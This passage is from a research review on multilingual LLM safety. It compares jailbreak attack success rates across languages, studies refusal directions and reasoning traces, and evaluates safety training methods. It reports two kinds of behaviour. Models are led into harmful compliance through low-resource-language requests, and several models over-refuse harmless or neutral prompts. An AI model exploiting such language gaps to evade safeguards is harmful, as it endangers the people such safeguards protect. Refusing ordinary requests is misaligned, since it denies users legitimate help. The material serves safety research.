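Touchent attributes this to the association in Japanese writing between nuclear weapons and the victims of the atomic bombings. In the scenario above, Sonnet used words about morality, human toll or disproportion in 80% of Japanese runs and 43% of English ones. It launched in 1 of the 13 English runs with such words and 11 of the 17 without them. But Touchent chose the words after reading the outputs, and a model that has already decided not to launch may use moral language to justify its decision.

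Tam and colleagues' cultural test, described earlier, gives little support to the broader idea that reasoning in a language helps a model draw on what speakers of that language know. Models from Chinese developers scored 2.6 points below the others on the test's questions about East Asia, even though they had presumably seen more text from the region.

### Is English the safest language?

Some models aren't safest in English, although the case for English reasoning assumes they are. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the MultiJail requests in ten languages. They ran most models at four levels of output randomness, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten responses to each request, for a total of 1.9 million.

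English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five for Claude. Many configurations are different settings of the same model, so they aren't independent evidence, but the proportion was similar when the researchers counted each model once (6 of 16). Grok's average attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, whereas the rate is usually lower in English.

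The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, a different collection of prompts, and English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. However, eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones among the 22. Some models do seem to be less safe in English, but which ones depends partly on the benchmark.

A high ASR in English could also mean that the requests work better in English, the language in which people first wrote them. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the models are the students and a safe response is a correct answer:

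P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ turns the result into a probability. The term θ is model j's general robustness, and δ is how much safer or less safe the model is in language L than in English. The term β is how hard request i is to handle safely, γ is the extra difficulty of language L for every model, and τ is the extra difficulty of that particular request in that language. The term α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones.

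The estimates of δ were mostly negative for Claude and GPT models, which were less safe outside English than expected from their English results. For Grok and DeepSeek, the estimates were mostly positive. All the models received the same translations, so weak translations alone can't explain why the families differ. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although native speakers found problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated. In one of these, a request about starting a car without its key had become a request about warming the car up.

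Zhang, Patel and colleagues varied the language of the request but did not control the language of the reasoning, so their results don't show that Grok would be less safe if it reasoned about a Bengali request in English. The results do remove the main reason to expect English reasoning to help, because Grok was no safer when the request itself was in English.

Other models still show the usual gap between high- and low-resource languages, and it is sometimes very wide. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models often still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so a general failure to follow instructions doesn't fully explain the drop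 in refusals.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found a similar gap in October using a measure that doesn't require judging answers. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. Each model first had to decide whether to fetch the page, and the record of tool calls showed its decision. On average, models fetched the page for 46.9% of English requests and 67.4% of requests in six other languages. All ten models had a higher average rate in the other languages than in English.

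Four closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, fetched pages for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so the increase was not simply due to a general rise in tool use.

In these tests, the developer's instructions to the model stayed in English. When Nawal and colleagues translated those instructions and the tool description, the rate at which the four closed models fetched pages for harmful requests rose by a further 5.8 to 12.1 points. English text around a request in another language therefore gave some protection. This is a hint that English elsewhere in the model's context can help, but it isn't a test of English reasoning.

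More refusals in English do not always indicate better judgement. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral prompts about people from different groups. The model refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. Over 60% of the refusals involved race or ethnicity, which suggests the model was reacting to particular English words. If reasoning in English activates a model's English refusal habits, it could also lead the model to refuse neutral prompts like these.

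### Refusals, misunderstandings and unusable answers

A model can fail to give a harmful answer because it refuses, misunderstands the request or writes something unusable. Most measures of attack success rate (ASR) count all three as safe. This is the main difficulty in comparing languages, because models misunderstand requests more often and write worse in low-resource languages.

Nawal and colleagues first asked models to summarize, in English, the goal of each harmful request. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The larger and closed models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in the same four languages.

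They then used a language model to sort the answers that a first judge had marked as harmless. The table gives the share that were refusals and the share that failed to do the task in any usable way. A few others turned out to be harmful.

| Language of the request | Small models, refusal | Small models, unusable | Closed models, refusal | Closed models, unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1% | 23.8% | 90.9% | 5.5% |
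| Chinese | 60.8% | 37.5% | 81.6% | 12.9% |
| Hindi | 47.9% | 49.6% | 92.2% | 4.5% |
| Swahili | 43.6% | 54.2% | 82.4% | 12.0% |
| Haitian Creole | 42.1% | 54.2% | 85.5% | 10.0% |
| Igbo | 27.3% | 71.1% | 65.6% | 27.8% |
| Lao | 23.3% | 71.2% | 88.2% | 8.2% |

For the small models, most of the "safe" answers in the four lower-resource languages were failures. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in those languages, which looks like an improvement. But refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Harm fell mainly on the requests that the models had not understood, from 63.8% to 53.7%. On requests they had understood, it went from 67.9% to 71.0%. (These last two comparisons leave out requests for copyrighted text.)

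The closed models, by contrast, gave harmful answers more often in other languages than in English. In every language, most of their harmless answers were refusals. People did not check the automated sorting of answers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the groups is large.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain Grok's high attack success rate in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found signs that Grok had not understood the request in only 2.2% of its responses. After they corrected for this, Grok was still 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in every low-resource language.

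Unusable answers can also hide a benefit of English reasoning. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Swahili. The numbers here are invented.

| Trace | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unusable answers | ASR | Harmful share of usable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 4 | 36 | 60 | 4% | 10% |
| English | 4 | 86 | 10 | 4% | 4.4% |

A model can have the same ASR in both conditions yet refuse more than twice as often when it reasons in English. Something like this could have happened in Tam and colleagues' test, where the ASR on Swahili prompts was 3.5% with English traces and 3.6% with Swahili traces. The same models were less than half as accurate on Swahili maths when they reasoned in Swahili as when they reasoned in English, so they probably also gave more unusable answers to the toxic prompts with Swahili traces. Better reasoning in English could also have the opposite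 effect, by turning an unusable answer into a competent harmful one. Without separate counts of refusals and unusable answers, nobody can tell which happened.

Al Sahili and colleagues also recommend measuring separately how models handle harmful requests, how often they over-refuse, and how well they reason. In their October 2026 tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 20 points of accuracy on MATH-500 in lower-resource languages, and Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 15. A fall in harmful answers in those languages could therefore come from weaker ability.

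The same problem appears in models that process images. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that harmful text inside a picture was much less effective when it was not in English, but models rarely refused it and instead seemed to have trouble reading it. The paper calls this "robustness-by-failure". This protection should disappear as models get better at the language.

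Models that refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) paired harmful prompts with harmless ones and found that GPT-OSS-20B, which reliably refused the harmful prompts, also refused 32% to 45% of the harmless ones. Only a few models, such as Qwen3.5-27B on one of the benchmarks, had a low attack success rate without refusing many harmless prompts.

Nawal and colleagues also tested the effect of the answer language, which matters because English reasoning normally ends with an answer in the user's language. They kept the request in English and the web page in another language, and told the model to answer in either English or the language of the page. For the four closed models, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% in English to 57.4% in the language of the page. The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi, with no clear change for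 Igbo and Swahili. Of the answers that became harmful, 52% had been refusals in English. An English request alone therefore did not keep these models safe when they had to answer in another language.

### Does thinking help equally in every language?

A separate question is whether a reasoning trace makes models safer at all, and whether it helps as much in Telugu as in English. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without thinking in English, Ukrainian and Telugu. It scored how much of a harmful task each agent completed over a multi-turn conversation, so a lower score is safer.

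Qwen3-Next comes in two versions, one that thinks before answering and one that doesn't. The thinking version was safer, scoring 14.5% lower in English, 14.4% lower in Ukrainian and 12.5% lower in Telugu. GPT-5.1 was also safer with thinking than without in all three languages, but it was safer at medium effort than at high effort, by 4.3% on average.

The benefit was therefore about as large in a low-resource language as in English. The paper's main text doesn't report which language the models reasoned in, so the benefit could come from reasoning in English, in the target language or in a mixture of the two. English is the most likely language for Qwen3-Next, because earlier Qwen3 models mostly reasoned in English about Telugu requests. The two versions of Qwen3-Next were also trained differently, which could account for some of the gap between them.

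Talokar and colleagues attacked these agents in English and six other languages and found no consistent gap between English and the rest. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. The models completed harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages, which is evidence against a general loss of ability outside English. However, in the conversations with Qwen3-Next, the researchers found that clumsy tool use caused many of the failed attacks in other languages, so lack of ability still played some part.

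Zhang, Patel and colleagues' figures for Grok allow another comparison, between the eight configurations that reason before answering and the eight that don't. The researchers give averages for all 16 and for the eight that don't reason, so we can calculate the average for the eight that do.

| Grok configurations | ASR, English | ASR, Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
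| All 16 | 22.0% | 12.3% |
| With reasoning (calculated) | 8.6% | 5.8% |

Reasoning was associated with a drop of about three-quarters in English and about two-thirds in Bengali. The gap between the languages shrank from 16.6 points to 2.8, mostly because English had much more room for improvement. Again, the language of the reasoning is unknown.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that thinking doesn't consistently improve safety decisions, even apart from any differences between languages.

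System cards, which are developers' reports on their own models, add some evidence on newer closed models. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of harmful requests with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking. The difference is within the margins of error, and Anthropic ran these tests only in English.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the model's system card, it responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of harmless ones, with minimal differences between languages. The results don't cover Swahili, Bengali or Telugu.

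## Why can safe reasoning in English lead to an unsafe answer in another language?

A model can identify a request as harmful in its English reasoning trace and then give a harmful answer in Nepali. This is puzzling only if the trace normally affects whether the model refuses, and two recent papers seem to disagree about whether it does.

### Does the trace decide whether a model refuses?

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether different traces for the same request lead to different outcomes. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, they had a model write five traces, then five answers following each trace. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the trace had no effect, the five answers following one trace would vary about as much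 as all 25 answers to the request. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | All answers to a request | Answers following the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Answers following the same trace varied much less in all four models. Some of the drop is a statistical artefact, because small samples tend to show less spread. If every answer had a 5% chance of full compliance whatever the trace, the measured spread would fall from about 0.18 with 25 answers to 0.09 with five. But sample size can't explain a drop of over 90% in GPT-OSS-20B, or why, on some requests, some traces led to refusals every time and others led to compliance every time.

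Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the trace the outcome becomes fixed. For each of two models, they chose 32 requests on which the trace clearly mattered, cut the traces after each sentence, and had the model continue from each cut ten times. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first few sentences, often just the first, settled most outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could have opposite effects. On one request, R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another, over 15 attempts each. Openings that described the request as coming from a user mostly led to refusals. The same sentences had similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. This fits the earlier suggestion that some effects of a prefill come from its opening words rather than its language.

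Ri, Panigrahi and Arora reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026). For each of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. The AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first word of the trace predicted almost nothing by itself, so the information was in the model's internal state, where it became readable only as the model finished processing the prompt.

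They also cut traces at several points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured how much the answers still varied with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This equals 1 for an even split and 0 when all or none of the answers are refusals. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. For a single trace, 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95% to 5%.

Later shifts in the trace between sentences that favoured refusing and sentences that favoured complying rarely affected the answer. Between 15% and 34% of traces had at least one such shift, but 71% to 92% of the shifts had no statistically significant effect. Turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests. It made three of the models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse both more often.

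These results conflict less than they appear to. Ri and colleagues' classifier mostly compares different requests, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues compare different traces for the same request. A classifier can be right about most requests even if the outcome for the rest depends on the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues' figures suggest that the request usually determines the outcome. An even split between refusal and full compliance would give a standard deviation of 0.5, but the average for Qwen3-8B was 0.105.

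A predictable outcome also doesn't prove that the trace has no effect. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could work out during the trace that a request is harmful and reach the same conclusion every time. The two papers agree that the trace's influence usually comes early. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, which both groups tested, are the hardest to reconcile, but the gradual pattern comes from 32 requests that the researchers selected because the trace mattered, and such requests are rare for this model.

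Neither group compared languages. But if a model's state after reading the request largely determines whether it complies, a request in Nepali could make compliance likely before the model writes any English reasoning. Improving the reasoning trace would then do little to make the answer safer.

### Giving the model the trace from the English request

Zhang and colleagues tested this with trace substitution in *ACTR*, their September 2026 paper on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B-it. For a Nepali request, they gave the model the English version and kept the reasoning trace it wrote. They then replaced the trace for the Nepali request with the English version's trace and had the model answer the Nepali request. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail with each trace.

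| Language of the request | Qwen3-8B, own trace | Qwen3-8B, trace from English request | Gemma4-12B, own trace | Gemma4-12B, trace from English request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 6.67% | 6.03% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 8.25% | 8.57% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 6.98% | 6.98% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 9.84% | 8.89% |
| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 7.62% | 6.67% |
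| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 11.11% | 10.79% |
| Average | 16.09% | 16.03% | 8.41% | 7.99% |

The substitution made almost no difference. Over the six languages, the averages amount to one fewer harmful answer out of 1,890 for Qwen3-8B and eight fewer for Gemma4-12B. If the trace alone decided the outcome, the rates should have moved towards the models' English rates of 11.8% and 4.8%. (Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give drops of 0.40 and 0.45 points over seven languages. These don't match their table but would be equally negligible.)

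Zhang and colleagues note that the original traces were often already in English. In those cases, they replaced an English trace about a Nepali request with an English trace about an English request, so the experiment tests the content of the trace more than its language. It is good evidence against the explanation that models give harmful answers because they misread the request while reasoning about it. If that were the main cause, a trace based on the English wording should have helped. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model that normally reasons in Nepali switches to English.

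These are also net changes. The new traces could have turned some harmful answers into refusals and a similar number of refusals into harmful answers, and the averages would look the same.

### Safe traces followed by harmful answers

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a safe reasoning trace came before an unsafe answer. The table shows this as a share of all MultiJail requests and, by calculation, as a share of the harmful answers.

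| Language | Qwen3-8B, all requests | Qwen3-8B, harmful answers | Gemma4-12B, all requests | Gemma4-12B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 3% | 1.9% | 40% |
| Chinese | 2.5% | 28% | 3.2% | 48% |
| Korean | 3.8% | 26% | 5.4% | 65% |
| Thai | 2.9% | 21% | 4.4% | 64% |
| Afrikaans | 4.8% | 31% | 6.0% | 61% |
| Nepali | 6.7% | 24% | 3.8% | 50% |
| Bengali | 5.7% | 36% | 6.7% | 60% |

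Harmful answers after safe traces were more common outside English in both models. But they make up only about a fifth to a third of Qwen3-8B's harmful answers in the other languages, so most of its harmful answers there followed a trace that the judge had not classed as safe. The share is larger for Gemma4-12B. These shares are rough because the two measurements may not have used exactly the same criteria.

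On AdvBench-X, Qwen3-8B followed a safe trace with an unsafe answer on 0% of English requests, 8.89% of Bengali ones and 13.97% of Nepali ones, while Gemma4-12B never exceeded 1.73%. However, the Qwen3-8B figures may be unreliable. Every nonzero one corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 315, the size of MultiJail, but most do not correspond to a whole number out of 520, the size of the original AdvBench. The Gemma4-12B figures do correspond to whole numbers out of 520. Zhang and colleagues may have used a smaller sample for Qwen3-8B or mixed up the two benchmarks, so the MultiJail results are safer to rely on.

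### Does the answer make less use of the trace?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model draws less on its trace when it answers in a language other than English. As a model writes each token of the answer, its attention layers combine information from earlier tokens, including the request, the trace and the answer so far. The think gap score compares how much of that information comes from the trace:

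think gap score = R(English) − R(other language)

R is the trace's average contribution. For each answer token and each layer in the second half of the model, the researchers divide the squared size of the part of the output that comes from the trace by the squared size of the whole output, then average the results. A positive score means the trace contributes less in the other language.

Languages with higher scores mostly had higher attack success rates. Nepali had the highest score and attack success rate for Qwen3-8B, as did Bengali for Gemma4-12B, but the pattern was less consistent for other languages.

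Length could explain part of this correlation. A refusal is often one or two sentences, while a harmful answer can be long, and a model writing the later parts of a long answer has more of the answer itself to draw on. A language with more harmful answers could therefore get a higher think gap score even if the trace did not help cause them. Models also split Nepali and Bengali into more tokens than English, which would have a similar effect. The formula does not correct for either problem.

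The paper includes a mathematical argument that a positive score goes with a weaker safety signal. It assumes that the signal from the trace in the other language is κ times as strong as in English, with κ at most 1. The trace's contribution is then multiplied by κ², so a signal 80% as strong would contribute 64% as much. Because the argument assumes that the signal is weaker, it shows only that the score would detect the weakening.

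Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that disabling a small set of internal units that matter mainly when the model thinks before answering made both models much less safe. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

### Rewarding answers that match the trace

The paper's training method, ACTR, is meant to make the answer follow the safety judgement in the trace. It uses a form of reinforcement learning similar to GRPO and compares eight attempts at each request. The training set has 700 harmful requests in six languages, none of them English. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, classifies the trace and the answer separately and gives a reward if the two classifications agree.

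| Trace | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1 |

An attempt with an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer therefore earns full reward. Suppose six of the eight attempts are safe throughout, one is unsafe throughout, and one has a safe trace but an unsafe answer. The advantage formula from earlier gives the first seven +0.38 each and the last −2.65, so training reinforces the fully unsafe attempt as much as each safe one. The model still becomes safer overall because most of the consistent attempts are safe. The same reward could make a model less safe if its traces were mostly unsafe.

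Zhang and colleagues chose this reward because rewarding only safe answers could teach the model to refuse everything. But their training requests are all harmful, so a model that refused everything would still earn full reward. The other half of the method, which changes only the selected internal units, seems to be what limits over-refusal. The table extends the earlier comparison with random units to Gemma4-12B. MultiJail figures are averages over seven languages, and the last column is calculated from the XSTest refusal rates.

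| Model and units trained | ASR, MultiJail | Safe prompts refused, XSTest | Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | Refusal accuracy, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 15.5% | 4.4% | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 1.9% | 52.0% | 86.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 1.6% | 6.4% | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, untrained | 7.9% | 4.8% | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemma4-12B, random | 1.9% | 46.8% | 83.0% | 66.4% |
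| Gemma4-12B, selected | 1.7% | 4.8% | 89.0% | 92.4% |

Gemma4-12B followed the same pattern as Qwen3-8B. Training random units lowered its ASR almost as much, but the model then refused nearly half of the safe prompts. XSTest is in English and the training was in six other languages, so over-refusal in Nepali or Bengali could be higher than measured here.

Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests too. Ri and colleagues tested six other training methods on Qwen3-8B. All six reduced harmful answers but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to between 28.0% and 45.5%. Their harmless prompts came from a different, larger collection, so the comparison with ACTR is indirect. If ACTR's over-refusal rate stays at 6.4% on harder prompts, it would be a real improvement.

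The safety gains extended to four languages outside the training set. In Swahili, Qwen3-8B's ASR fell from 62.9% to 1.3%. Gemma4-12B improved less, and its ASR in Javanese fell only from 10.8% to 8.6%. Accuracy on school maths did not fall, and Qwen3-8B's average on MGSM rose from 85.0% to 89.2%.

These results don't show that ACTR works by repairing the link between trace and answer. Qwen3-8B's ASR in English fell from 11.8% to 0.6%, but only 0.3% of English requests had a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer, so repairing all of those cases would have made almost no difference. In Bengali, ASR fell by 11.7 points, about twice the share of requests with this mismatch. The training must also have made the traces safer or made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general.

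### The answer language as a weak point

If the trace doesn't cause most of the gap, the likely remaining causes are the languages of the request and the answer. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two languages by changing one at a time. They tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat on MultiJail. Neither model writes a reasoning trace, so the results apply only to requests and answers.

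| Request | Answer | Llama3-8B, high-resource | Llama3-8B, low-resource | DeepSeek-7B, high-resource | DeepSeek-7B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target language | Target language | 2.1% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 28.0% |
| English | Target language | 1.9% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 27.1% |
| Target language | English | 1.2% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

For low-resource languages, putting the request in English lowered Llama3-8B's attack success rate by 5.8 points, while having the model answer in English lowered it by 15.9. For DeepSeek-7B, the reductions were 0.9 and 24.0 points. Both models could usually refuse in English but were much worse at refusing in a low-resource language, whichever language the request was in.

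A model that reasons in English is in a similar position to the case in the middle row of the table. It has an English version of the request, but it has to write the refusal in a language in which it has rarely been trained to refuse. The results of Nawal and colleagues, described earlier, also fit this account, because the closed models they tested gave more harmful answers when they had to switch from English to another language, although there was no clear change in Igbo or Swahili.

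The design has two weaknesses. When Zhang, Guo and colleagues asked for an answer in English, they added a short English instruction that the first condition didn't have, so some of the benefit could come from the added English text. They also counted only requests for which the model used the right language in all three conditions. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out cases where the model could not write in the language at all.

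The language of the request still has some effect. Zhang, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to see which words were candidates as Llama3-8B began its answer. When the model had to answer in Swahili or Javanese, English refusal words such as "sorry" were among the top 40 candidates about four times as often if the request was in English. Answers in other languages had stayed unsafe even when the request was in English, so their training method pairs English requests with refusals in those languages.

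However, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (September 2026) found in *IndicSafeEval* that requiring answers in English raised the attack success rate on Punjabi requests about illegal activity from 68.9% to 82.2%, perhaps because the models write more capable answers in English.

### Do models recognise harm that they fail to act on?

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes harmful prompts. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the points for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones to get a direction from "harmless" to "harmful". Adding this direction to the model's internal state tends to make the model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply. Some papers call it a harmfulness direction, and others call it a refusal direction.

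*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction extracted from English also controls refusal in 13 other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked nearly as well. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B stopped the model from complying with harmful requests in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

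Wang and colleagues argue that even if languages share a refusal direction, refusal fails in some of them because the model is worse at recognising harmful prompts in those languages. They used a silhouette score, with a maximum of 1, to measure how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. But the score doesn't reliably predict behaviour. Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

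Aziz, Hanif and Koto, in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), studied three of the same models and reached a different conclusion, that the models had the information needed to recognize harmful prompts but didn't act on it. They used ten high-resource languages to find a direction in the models' representations, then tested whether it could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in 13 other languages. In most of the 13, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. This often held even where the model refused under a quarter of harmful requests.

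A likely reason is that harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger amount. To use this in practice, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to add the direction, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. This widened the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in low-resource languages from 34.1 points to 54.5.

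"Action failure" is a slightly misleading name for this, because a lower score means that the model represents the harm more weakly, which is partly a failure of recognition. The model also may not use the information that lets a researcher's classifier pick out harmful prompts. A weak signal isn't the only problem, since the model still gave harmful answers to some requests after the researchers added the direction.

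### Is the refusal direction really universal?

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026), Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

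Belarusian behaved like the languages in the original study. Its direction affected refusal in English and Tajik strongly, and in Bashkir weakly. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect on English, and no reliable effect even on their own languages. This was easy to miss, because compliance in Bashkir was 72% after Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction, which looks like a successful intervention until one compares it with the original 88%. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for compliance each intervention used up:

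Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests, Δ was −1.30. Removing a working refusal direction should give a value close to 1.

This narrows the claim of universality but doesn't overturn it. Wang and colleagues had limited the claim to languages in which the model already refuses reliably, which excludes Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction also cut compliance substantially, to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model seems to have a refusal mechanism that could work in these languages, but prompts in them rarely activate it. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik may have failed because they were averaged from too few examples. Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues' procedure, which discards harmful prompts that the model isn't inclined to refuse, and that could leave very few in a language where it refuses almost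 nothing.

### Sarvam-30B

All the models in the last two sections answer without writing a reasoning trace first. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied a model that does write one, Sarvam-30B, an open-weight model for English and the major Indian languages. They tested it in August 2026 in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. When the request was in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in the trace were in the English alphabet, so in practice the model was reasoning in English.

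Kompella and Mahajan first compared the harm directions for the six languages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle of the model, the similarity was about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, so the model represents harm in nearly the same way in all six. But the English signal was stronger, with a size of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the others. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap is "not a failure to detect harm", but their figures, like those of Aziz and colleagues, are consistent with a shared signal that is weaker outside English.

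Next, they compared the model's internal states when it refused and when it complied. The difference was small in the early layers and large in the last ones, and it was almost at right angles to the harm direction (a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer). Recognising harm and producing a refusal are therefore largely separate processes in this model, which would explain how recognition can be similar across languages while refusal differs.

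Strengthening the harm signal once, in the middle of Sarvam-30B, made a refusal more likely for about two layers, but the effect was gone by the output. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened it at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with, compared with 4% of harmless ones. Because there were so few test cases, the true figure for harmful requests could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Refusal in Sarvam-30B seems to build up over many tokens, which fits the gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B.

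The late layers may also process each language differently. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token through only a few of its 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely associated with harmful prompts. In the middle of the model, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language. In the last layer, it shared at most two, about what chance would produce. A language could therefore share the common harm signal but lack experts that turn it into a refusal. This mechanism is plausible but unproven, since the final layers of a multilingual model have to specialise by language anyway to produce words.

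A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also shared experts across languages in its middle layers and used separate ones in its final layers. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Kompella and Mahajan ran it without a reasoning trace, so the evidence that refusal builds up during generation comes only from Sarvam-30B.

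## In which language should safety reasoning be trained?

To teach a model to reason about safety, developers need example requests, each with a reasoning trace and an answer. They can leave everything in English, translate only the requests, or translate the traces too. English examples take the least work because they already exist. Long traces are the hardest part to translate.

One small experiment from January 2026 compared all three options. It builds on deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models to reason about written safety rules.

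### Reasoning about a written policy

Older safety training gives a model examples of good and bad answers and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other early reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give the model a request along with the relevant part of the safety policy, and record its trace and answer. Then delete the policy from the recorded example.
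3. Fine-tune the model on these examples. The policy is no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it in its trace.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the policy scores the answers.

People write the policy, but nobody has to write or label the traces. OpenAI reports that o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest.

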